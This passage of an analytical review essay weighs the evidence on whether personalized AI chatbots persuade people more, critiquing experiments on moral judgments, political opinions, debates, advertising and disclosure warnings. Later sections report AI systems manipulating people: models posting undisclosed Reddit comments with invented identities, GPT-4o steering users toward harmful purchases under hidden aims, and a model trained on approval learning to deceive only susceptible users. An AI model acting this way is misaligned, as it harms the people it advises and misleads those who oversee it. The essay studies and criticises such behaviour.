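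These effects are large, but participants also spent a lot of time talking with the models. The first study produced 6,106 exchanges, or about 49 per person, compared with about six in the study on transgender rights. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers or the model's argument about a particular case. New dilemmas at the final stage would have better tested whether their moral outlook had changed. Everyone talked to one of the two models, so the study had no control group to show how much judgments shift when people simply reconsider the dilemmas.

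The other experiment did include a neutral conversation, but it was much smaller. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong, 47 of whom returned about two weeks later. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of these acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment and four others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

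The persuasive chatbot argued against the participant's starting position, for leniency if she had rated an act above 5 and for a stricter judgment if she had rated it below 5. When it argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. For 26 people, it also argued that some of their ratings were too lenient, and the average of those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed. The title calls these changes lasting, and the abstract says that the effects grew stronger, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant.

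Choosing the direction in this way makes the results difficult to interpret, because the chatbot always pushed ratings the way they tend to move without any persuasion. Any single rating depends partly on chance. Someone in a harsh mood may give an act an 8 and on another day give it a 7, while someone who gives it a 2 may later give it a 3. Ratings far from the middle therefore tend to move back toward it, a pattern called regression to the mean. The stable average in the neutral condition does little to rule this out, because it combined people with high and low first ratings, and their movements toward the middle could cancel out.

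Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out regression to the mean. A better design would choose the direction of persuasion at random for each scenario, but their chatbot did this only when the first rating was exactly 5. With so few participants, any real effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. But people can notice that a chatbot is trying to change their minds and like it just as much, so the researchers would have learned more by asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

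## Experiments that compare personalization with other sources of persuasion

Any difference between a personalized chatbot and an equally capable generic one is likely to be small, so comparing them takes a great many conversations. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected enough for this comparison, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Many participants took part more than once.

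Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the position again. The positions covered 707 issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its strategy and whether it had personal information about the participant, so they could compare the effects of personalization and the other factors on one scale.

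### Three ways to use personal information

The simplest method put two things in the model's prompt: the participant's first rating and her own written explanation of it.

Another method was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. The team used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from its first experiment. About half included the participant's rating and explanation, along with nine other facts about the participant, such as age, education, party and how important the issue was to them.

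The third method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. In the personalized version, the reward model also used the participant's personal information.

The table shows how many points personal information added in some of these tests.

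| Method | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Prompt, open models | 0.06 (−0.54 to 0.66) |
| Prompt, GPT-4o | 0.62 (0.23 to 1.01) |
| Fine-tuning, open models | 0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) |
| Reward model, open models | 0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |
| Average of all 11 estimates | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

Without personal information, the chatbots moved people by 8.5 points, so personalization made them about 5% more persuasive. None of the 11 estimates of this gain reached one point. The average gain is clearly above zero, but most of the earlier experiments were far too small to detect a gain of this size.

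These results are only indirect evidence about value profiles. Someone who explains her view by calling a tax unfair reveals something about her values, but the models received neither scores from a moral questionnaire nor months of earlier conversations.

### Model size, training and prompts

Several other changes added more than personal information did:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
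| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.59 |
| Prompting the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Replacing a 200-word message with a conversation (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

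Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the persuasive power of AI in the near future will probably come more from post-training and prompting than from personalization or larger models. The figures mostly support this, except that on commercial models the reward model's gain of 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05) is too close to the 0.43 points from personal information to say which is larger. The strongest evidence for post-training comes from the two versions of GPT-4o, which the team treats as equal in size. Customers can choose between such versions but can't do the training themselves.

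The ranking also doesn't account for cost. Using ten times as much computation is very expensive, whereas adding a few lines about the user to a prompt costs almost nothing. A sender who already has the data might therefore personalize messages even for a gain of half a point. The team also notes that small effects can matter when a system talks to very many people.

### Moral reframing against seven other strategies

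Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Another described all the strategies and let the model use any or none of them. The table compares the other prompts with the basic one and gives the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Strategy | Points compared with basic prompt | Claims per conversation |
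|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Free choice of strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Techniques from parliamentary debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Showing that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic prompt | – | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Moral reframing persuaded people by roughly 7.6 points compared with no persuasive conversation. But a model told to appeal to a person's core moral values was less persuasive than one told simply to persuade. The difference was 1.8 points in the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

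This counts against value-matched framing by chatbots, but it doesn't show that matching itself fails. Models prompted to appeal to values made half as many factual claims as those with the basic prompt. If each claim adds 0.30 points, as the team estimates, the missing claims account for about 0.7 of the 1.8 points. The models also had to infer people's values, which GPT-4o did badly in the experiment on transgender rights even when it had questionnaire scores. A fairer test would give two chatbots the same facts and have only one connect them to the person's values.

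### Dense information and its accuracy

Across the eight strategies, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.77, although the uncertainty is large (0.09 to 0.99). Other changes followed the same pattern. The reward model made open models more persuasive and led them to make more claims, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted for facts. Overall, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the experimental conditions produced, and 75% among commercial models.

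However, none of the experiments varied the number of claims by itself. A prompt that asks for facts also changes the length and tone of a reply. More claims also did not always make replies more persuasive. In the third experiment, the prompt about other people's agreement nearly tripled the number of claims but persuaded slightly less than the basic prompt. A claim that many others support a policy may be easy to check without giving anyone a reason to support the policy.

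The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of the claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. About 81% of all the claims counted as accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. In the conversations that the team expected to be most persuasive, the models moved people by 15.9 points and made 22.5 claims per conversation. Of those claims, 30%, or nearly seven per conversation, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

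The false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims did not increase persuasion once the team controlled for the total number of claims. A sender who insisted on accuracy might therefore lose little persuasiveness, provided the model could find enough true claims to make.

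### Customized messages and conversations about immigration and schools

Argyle and colleagues tested tailoring and conversation in the same design. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's starting position. It used one of four methods:

- a single generic message;
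- a single message written from what the participant had told the survey about herself;
- a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4 argued directly;
- a conversation of six turns modeled on motivational interviewing, a counseling method in which people find their own reasons to change.

The researchers had predicted that persuasion would increase in that order. All four methods were persuasive, with average effects of about 2.5 to 4 points, but neither the customized message nor the conversations were clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

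They say their design could detect differences of 2 points or more. The result is therefore evidence against a large gain from tailoring, but it is compatible with the 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found. An experiment of this kind would need more than 20 times as many participants to detect a gain that small.

The two teams disagree about conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it was more persuasive than a written message by about 3 points or more. Argyle and colleagues did not detect this advantage, although their study should have been able to. The results may differ because Argyle's team checked that its four methods made similar arguments. If conversations usually persuade because they have room for more facts, keeping the arguments similar would remove much of their advantage. The studies also used different models and topics, so this explanation is a guess.

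### What 64.4% and 81.2% compare

The most frequently cited evidence for personalization comes from a debate experiment. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had participants debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents personal information about the participant. In this working paper, which had 820 participants, people who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal information had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human. In the version published in 2025, which had 900 participants, the increase was 81.2%.

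Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people moved toward a human opponent's position, the odds would be 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% would give 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of people. The share would rise by 14 percentage points, a relative increase of just under half, not 81%.

The published figure of 64.4% is the same result expressed as a share of pairs. Each hypothetical pair consists of one person who debated the personalized GPT-4 and one who debated a human, and pairs in which both opponents were equally persuasive are excluded. If GPT-4 had no advantage, it would be the more persuasive opponent in half of the remaining pairs, for odds of 1. Odds of 1.812 correspond to 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4% of pairs.

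Press reports that describe personalized messages as "65 per cent more persuasive" make two mistakes. They treat a share of pairs, where 50% would mean no advantage, as a percentage increase. They also imply that the figure compares personalized messages with generic ones, when it compares a personalized GPT-4 with human opponents.

The gain from tailoring is how much more persuasive GPT-4 is with personal information than without it. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not significant (p = 0.31). The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes GPT-4 as about as persuasive as a human opponent, and as more persuasive when it had minimal personal information. These results don't show that the information made the difference, because one result can be significant and the other not without the two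 differing significantly from each other.

Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 without personal information raised the odds by 25% compared with a human. Personalization would then raise the odds by about 45% compared with GPT-4 without it (1.817 / 1.25). With p = 0.31, a 25% increase has a standard error of about 0.22 on the log-odds scale. If the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 were equally uncertain, its p-value would be about 0.09. The debates would then suggest, but not establish, a worthwhile gain from tailoring.

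### Where the advantage over expert humans came from

If models persuade mainly through the amount of information they provide, they should lose their advantage when they have to write as slowly and briefly as people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The models, instructed to provide information, still moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

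The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models' averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. The team then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, and limited the AI to human length and speed in one group of conversations. The coached debaters still lost to the unrestricted models by 4.1 points but tied with the restricted ones (a difference of 0.0, from −1.7 to 1.6).

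The restriction cut the models' factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their sense that the other side understood them fell by about 7 points, so feeling understood may depend partly on getting a full answer.

The human persuaders also provide some evidence about appeals to values. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. However, the persuaders chose their own strategies, so those who argue well from facts may have chosen to use them.

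As in the 2025 experiments, accuracy mattered little to participants. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the other side had made things up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In a separate test with real money, the model, which used facts about what a donation achieves, raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

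These tests show how persuasive a chatbot can be when it relies on facts, which gives tailoring a harder benchmark to beat. None of them compared a tailored conversation with a generic one.

### Why the results on personalization conflict

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled published experiments and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53). The model, the design of the conversation and the subject area together explained about 82% of the variation between studies, but with so few studies, several factors can fit the results well by chance. Personalization was not one of these factors, and an average comparison of models with humans does not show whether tailored messages persuade more than generic ones.

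Teeny and Matz attributed the null result of Hackenburg and Margetts to profiles that contained too little data, but the amount of data can't explain the whole pattern. The study by Salvi and colleagues seemed to favor personalization most, yet it gave GPT-4 only minimal personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models more and found that personalization increased persuasion by half a point.

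The choice of comparison explains more of the conflict. Salvi and colleagues' headline figures are relative to human opponents, while the 0.43-point figure is relative to equally capable chatbots.

A strong generic chatbot also leaves less for a profile to add. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested several reasons why more claims might persuade better, one of which is that a person is more likely to come across an argument that suits her. Suppose each argument has a 5% chance of being one that moves a given person, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n arguments does so is

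P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

P is 23% with 5 arguments, 46% with 12, and 85% with 37. A perfect profile that always found the right argument would raise P to 100%, which would help a sender limited to 5 arguments much more than one who can make 37. The real numbers are unknown, and people may stop reading long before the 37th argument. But the example shows how a chatbot can do without a profile by covering many possible concerns. It also suggests that value-matching should help most where space is short, as in an advertisement or a text message.

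Chatbots also tailor their arguments without a profile. Suppose a woman who opposes a new housing estate mentions that her daughter can't find a flat. A chatbot with no prior information about her can then talk about young families, but researchers would still count the conversation as generic. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with and without personal information, so they measured only how much knowing something beforehand added to what the chatbot learned as it talked to people. The total benefit of tailoring could be larger than 0.43 points.

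Some signs suggest that this hidden tailoring isn't very powerful in short conversations. Deep canvassing, in which the chatbot first draws out a person's views, was the least persuasive of the eight strategies, perhaps because the questions used up turns that could have gone to arguments. In Argyle and colleagues' experiment, neither the customized message nor the comparison message could respond to the reader, so the comparison group received no hidden tailoring. The customized message still had no clear advantage.

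A direct test would have some participants talk with a chatbot and show others the arguments it had made to somebody else about the same issue, with the same number of claims in both conditions. Any advantage of the live conversation would then come from the chatbot's responses to the person and from the experience of taking part, not from extra facts. If adapting to replies turned out to matter a lot, deleting the nurse's stored profile would protect her only temporarily, because the chatbot could adapt to her again once she talked about her grandchildren.

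## Evidence from longer use, field trials and systems with hidden aims

The retired nurse had talked to her chatbot for months before she asked about the fund. Those conversations gave it far more material for a profile than a survey provides, and gave her time to trust it. If she hesitated, it could bring up the fund again the following week. She also didn't know about the commission. Single-session experiments leave out most of these conditions, which researchers have usually studied only one or two at a time.

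### Inferring values from conversation

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that everyday conversations with chatbots contain personal details that, in combination, can reveal things users don't expect. How useful the resulting profile is to a persuader depends on its accuracy.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people in their twenties to text a chatbot about their daily lives for one to seven weeks. Participants also filled in a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 values, including security, tradition and self-direction (independence of thought and action). A model then answered the same questionnaire for each person, using only the chat log. Its answers agreed moderately with the participants' own, but it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. When participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values,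 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers.

The model may have underestimated how much people valued tradition because they seldom mentioned it. *Value Faces* (2026), which also rates Schwartz's values from conversations, reports that models gave low scores to values nobody had discussed unless the models could answer "no data". A profile built from chats about work and hobbies could therefore miss a person's religious commitments.

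The chat logs were more useful for imitating participants. Yun and colleagues had a model answer questions about wealth, community and personal matters as if it were each participant. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100%, participants gave an average of 77% to answers based on their chats, 73% to answers based on their questionnaires and 51% to answers based on random values. These ratings mix values with style, so a high score may only mean that the model copied a participant's slang. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited it through their own networks.

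Correlations from personality research allow a rough comparison with the earlier example of frames A and B, where matching paid off only if the profile put people in the right group more than two thirds of the time. If true and inferred scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at r, and the sender divides people at the average, the share that ends up in the right group is

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

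The share of people put in the right group reaches two thirds when the correlation, r, is 0.5. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a model that inferred personality from job interviews with an average correlation of 0.37, which would put 62% of people in the right group. At that accuracy, a sender who matched the frame to each person's inferred group would do worse than one who sent frame A to everyone. A sender who switched to frame B only when at least two-thirds sure would switch for about 14% of people and gain about 0.06 points out of a possible 1.0.

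Richer material can produce better profiles. The same article describes models built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The models reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did when they answered again. The nurse's chatbot had more than two hours of conversation, but those conversations weren't designed to cover her whole life.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) infers personality from public chatbot logs and warns that such profiles are not reliable for any one person. That is a strong objection to using them for diagnosis, but a seller can tolerate many individual errors as long as the profiles raise total sales.

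### Five days of personalized advice

A chatbot that remembers someone might also win her trust or attachment, which could make her easier to persuade later. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested at Google DeepMind whether personalization increases trust and attachment. In the study, 992 people discussed their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model had no personal information, a second group's received summaries of the earlier sessions, and a third group's received a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire about their background, psychology and daily life. The models gave advice and had no instructions to sell anything or change anyone's opinion, so the study did not measure persuasion.

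Participants clearly noticed the personalization. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day. Average closeness was 4.16 without personal information, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the questionnaire group and the group without personal information is about −0.2 to 0.3 points. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points over the five sessions, so personalization did not cause most of the growth, but it may have contributed modestly.

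Personalization also had no detectable effect on how competent or useful people found the chatbot, how much they said they had revealed, or whether they regretted sharing information. In a separate task, participants judged the chatbot's suggestions for new uses of a household item. Those who had talked to a personalized model accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others did.

Members of the memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions, and a count of personal details in their messages rose faster than in the group without personalization. These results were exploratory, and the team did not correct them for multiple comparisons, so chance could explain them. If the second result holds up, people reveal more than they realize to a chatbot that remembers them, which gives it more to remember.

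On the first day, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model may put people off if it seems to know too much too soon. But the memory group's model still had an empty memory that day and had only received the same instructions on how to personalize, so the wording of those instructions probably explains at least that group's result. The questionnaire group's gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.

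Five days is still a short time, and the researchers chose the topics. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which Akbulut and colleagues summarize, also found that access to past conversations did not make a chatbot more likable or affect people's emotional health, but did make people see it more as a friend than as a tool. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. If people follow advice so readily, a company with a hidden aim may not need a detailed profile of them.

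### The Reddit experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. The accounts passed as human, and neither the forum's users nor its moderators knew about the experiment.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalized replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's earlier posts. Forum-style replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to the team's draft, personalized replies earned deltas about 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, forum-style replies 9% and ordinary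 human comments 3%.

The draft's main claim was that the models persuaded people three to six times as often as human users did. That comparison is weak because human users choose which posts to answer and often write only a line or two. In some comments, the models also falsely claimed a relevant identity, such as being a rape survivor or a trauma counselor, and a made-up experience may earn a delta that an honest argument would not.

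The gain from tailoring was only one percentage point. Even if every comment counted as a separate test and the three groups were equal in size, its margin of error would be more than four points in either direction. The experiment also provides little evidence about value profiles, because the researchers personalized by demographics rather than by values.

The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. After an outcry over the lack of consent, the researchers decided not to publish. The draft never went through peer review, so its figures are not established. The experiment did show that undisclosed model-written comments could circulate for months in a forum whose members enjoy challenging arguments.

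### Agents with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied hidden aims directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably didn't exist, or one with a low price and a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

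GPT-4o played one of three roles. The neutral agent was told to help the user. The manipulative agent was told it would earn 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third agent had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Share of decisions | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
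|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The article's abstract gives different figures for the first row, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden aim. In both versions, the hidden aim increased harmful choices about purchases by more than 26 percentage points.

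This large effect doesn't measure a gain from tailoring, because all three agents received the participant's personality scores. A model with the same aim and no scores might have done just as well. The experiment also doesn't show how much the secrecy mattered, because no group knew its agent's aim. Participants had no money at stake and knew nothing about the invented products beyond short descriptions. The nurse could check the fund's record, but only if she thought to do so.

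Giving the agent the list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices, so a company would not need expertise in psychology to get this effect from GPT-4o. When the agent with the list advised on purchases, it mostly stressed how pleasant an option would be (30% of replies) or diverted attention from its drawbacks (23%). It rarely used guilt (2%) or made up information (4%). The nurse's chatbot also made a pleasant appeal and left something out.

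Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. In the purchase decisions, 87% of those who talked to the agent with a hidden aim found it helpful, compared with 98% of those who talked to the neutral agent. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but the researchers had not asked about one, so more may have been suspicious.

A system can also hide the information it uses. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people talk to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot argued against opinions participants had chosen themselves. In half of the conversations, it received figures on how much these signals had varied during each turn, and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without saying so. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the study.

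Before participants learned of the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over the whole study, their opinions moved 0.57 points further toward its position (0.06 to 1.07). This equals about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, more than the total effect of 8.5 points for a chatbot without personal information in the large British experiments. With only 24 participants, the estimate is more likely to be exaggerated than accurate, and the lower end of the interval corresponds to only one point on the 100-point scale.

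The source of the advantage is also unclear, because the experiment always combined the signals with the instructions. The adaptive chatbot asked questions in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% for the ordinary one, and a chatbot that asks fewer questions and asserts more might persuade better even without signals such as heart rate. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both signals and instructions, but in only 15% when it had instructions alone, so the signals did change what the model wrote. To test whether the signals also made it more persuasive, the researchers could have given it the same instructions with another person's signals.

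### Training on user approval

Sabour and colleagues wrote the harmful aim into the prompt, but a model can also learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win approval from users simulated by another model. In some of these simulations, the model learned to encourage harmful habits or to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the model learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest.

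An invented example shows why training can have this result. Suppose that all users approve of honest answers 60% of the time. Suppose also that the 2% of users who are susceptible to manipulation approve of manipulative answers 90% of the time, and that other users approve of them 20% of the time.

| Model's behavior | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
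| Honest with everyone | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Manipulates only the susceptible | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

Training that rewards approval will favor the last row if the model can tell the groups apart, and the profile that lets it answer people on their own terms could help it do so. A developer who watched only the average would see it rise by 0.6 percentage points, which looks like a slight improvement.

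Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out manipulative answers. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Susceptibility was easy to recognize in their simulated users and may be harder to recognize in real people. Sabour and colleagues did find that people with lower self-esteem moved toward harmful purchases more often, but self-esteem was one of many characteristics they tested.

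Later evidence from real users is more about flattery than targeting. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively agreeable, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The episode confirms that training on approval can go wrong in a commercial product, but it is not evidence that the product singled out susceptible people.

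### Chatbot memory and advertising

Companies have begun using chatbot conversations to choose ads. Meta announced in October 2025 that, starting in December, it would use conversations with its AI in most countries to personalize the posts and ads people see. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health or political views to choose ads.

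OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for some American users. When the test began in February, the company said it would match ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. It also said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. The same month, Anthropic said it would keep its chatbot Claude free of ads.

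These announcements describe microtargeting but not value-matched framing, because the companies use conversations to choose which ads to show, not to word them. Meta's exclusions cover some of the subjects that reveal values most clearly, but they would not cover a grandmother's remarks about her family.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warned that companies might sell control over a chatbot's biases to the highest bidder. OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of answers addresses that danger. The nurse's chatbot put the sales pitch into its advice, which such a promise forbids. Users can't easily verify the promise, because one answer doesn't show what the model would have written without the advertiser.

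### Persuasive ability and influence

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that language models persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will make as much difference in the world as some fear. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but outside the laboratory a persuader must first get people's attention and then shift views they already hold. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, considers both harder than producing a persuasive argument.

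Cost estimates give his argument some support. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. This saving is far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing messages. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes opinions.

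The argument is strongest for political campaigns that have to reach strangers, and applies less well to a company whose chatbot people already consult. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI daily. The nurse started the conversation about her savings, so the company did not have to compete for her attention. She also had no settled view of the fund to defend.

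Opposing messages may also cancel out, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* suggests. In an election, both sides can use the same models, and voters hear from each. But in the nurse's conversation, no rival adviser argued for leaving her money in the deposit account.

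## Whether warnings and disclosure protect people

The retired nurse had no rival adviser, but a notice on her screen might have put her on guard. The company could have disclosed that she was talking to an AI, that the AI had tailored its answer to her, or that the company would earn a commission if she bought the fund. People call all three disclosures transparency, so they are easy to confuse. The nurse already knew she was talking to an AI, and the mention of her grandchildren hinted at the tailoring, so only the commission would have given her a new reason to doubt the advice.

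### Warnings that an ad is tailored

Carrella and colleagues tested a popup that a browser extension might show when an ad suits someone's personality unusually well. They matched real political ads from Facebook to people's openness, as Simchon and colleagues had done, and recruited people whose openness was in the top or bottom 30%. Each person rated the text of 15 ads on a five-point scale. Five ads were mismatched to the person, five were matched, and five were matched and came with the popup, which stayed on screen until closed. In the second and third samples, the popup said that the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that the likely reason was psychological microtargeting.

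| Sample | Advantage of matched over mismatched ads (95% confidence interval) | Reduction from the popup (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 666 people | 0.22 points (0.06 to 0.37) | 0.03 points (−0.04 to 0.10) |
| 432 people | 0.15 points (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.03 points (−0.04 to 0.11) |
| 669 people | 0.17 points (0.01 to 0.33) | 0.06 points (0.00 to 0.13) |

The popup warning may have reduced the advantage of matching a little, but it clearly did not eliminate it. On average, the popup removed a little under a quarter of the advantage. The team treats this effect as practically zero because it fell within 0.126 points of zero. But the whole advantage was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so an effect within that range could still remove a good part of it.

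The ratings included whether people liked the ad and would click on it, and someone can like an ad while discounting its claims. There were also no generic ads for comparison, so part of the matched ads' advantage may have come from mismatched ads putting people off. A warning on matched ads could not change that effect.

People may care more about where the data came from than about the tailoring itself. Carrella and colleagues told participants that the popup relied on their own answers to an earlier survey, which may have made the targeting seem harmless. In Harvard Business School experiments described by The Intercept, people browsing a website saw the same ad with different explanations of why they were seeing it. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the finding that ads worked less well when people learned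 that the advertiser had used data from outside the site or had inferred things about them that they had never stated. A notice telling the nurse what the chatbot had concluded from her remarks about her family might therefore bother her more than the words "tailored to you".

Some people may even take a tailoring notice as a recommendation. Carrella and colleagues suggest that their participants may have read the popup as confirmation that the ad suited them. In a dissertation on targeting disclosures, Jansen tested a notice modeled on Instagram's misinformation warnings. It made people more likely to recognize that an ad was targeted at them, but this recognition led them to see more benefits in the targeting and did not raise their privacy concerns. In another of the dissertation's studies, people who noticed the targeting resisted the message more and viewed the politician less favorably,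 though they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

### Labels that say the speaker is an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Messages with the AI label persuaded people by 1.04 points less than messages with the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the result can't be explained by people overlooking the label. An AI label might still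 weaken a message somewhat, especially if it left out the word "expert".

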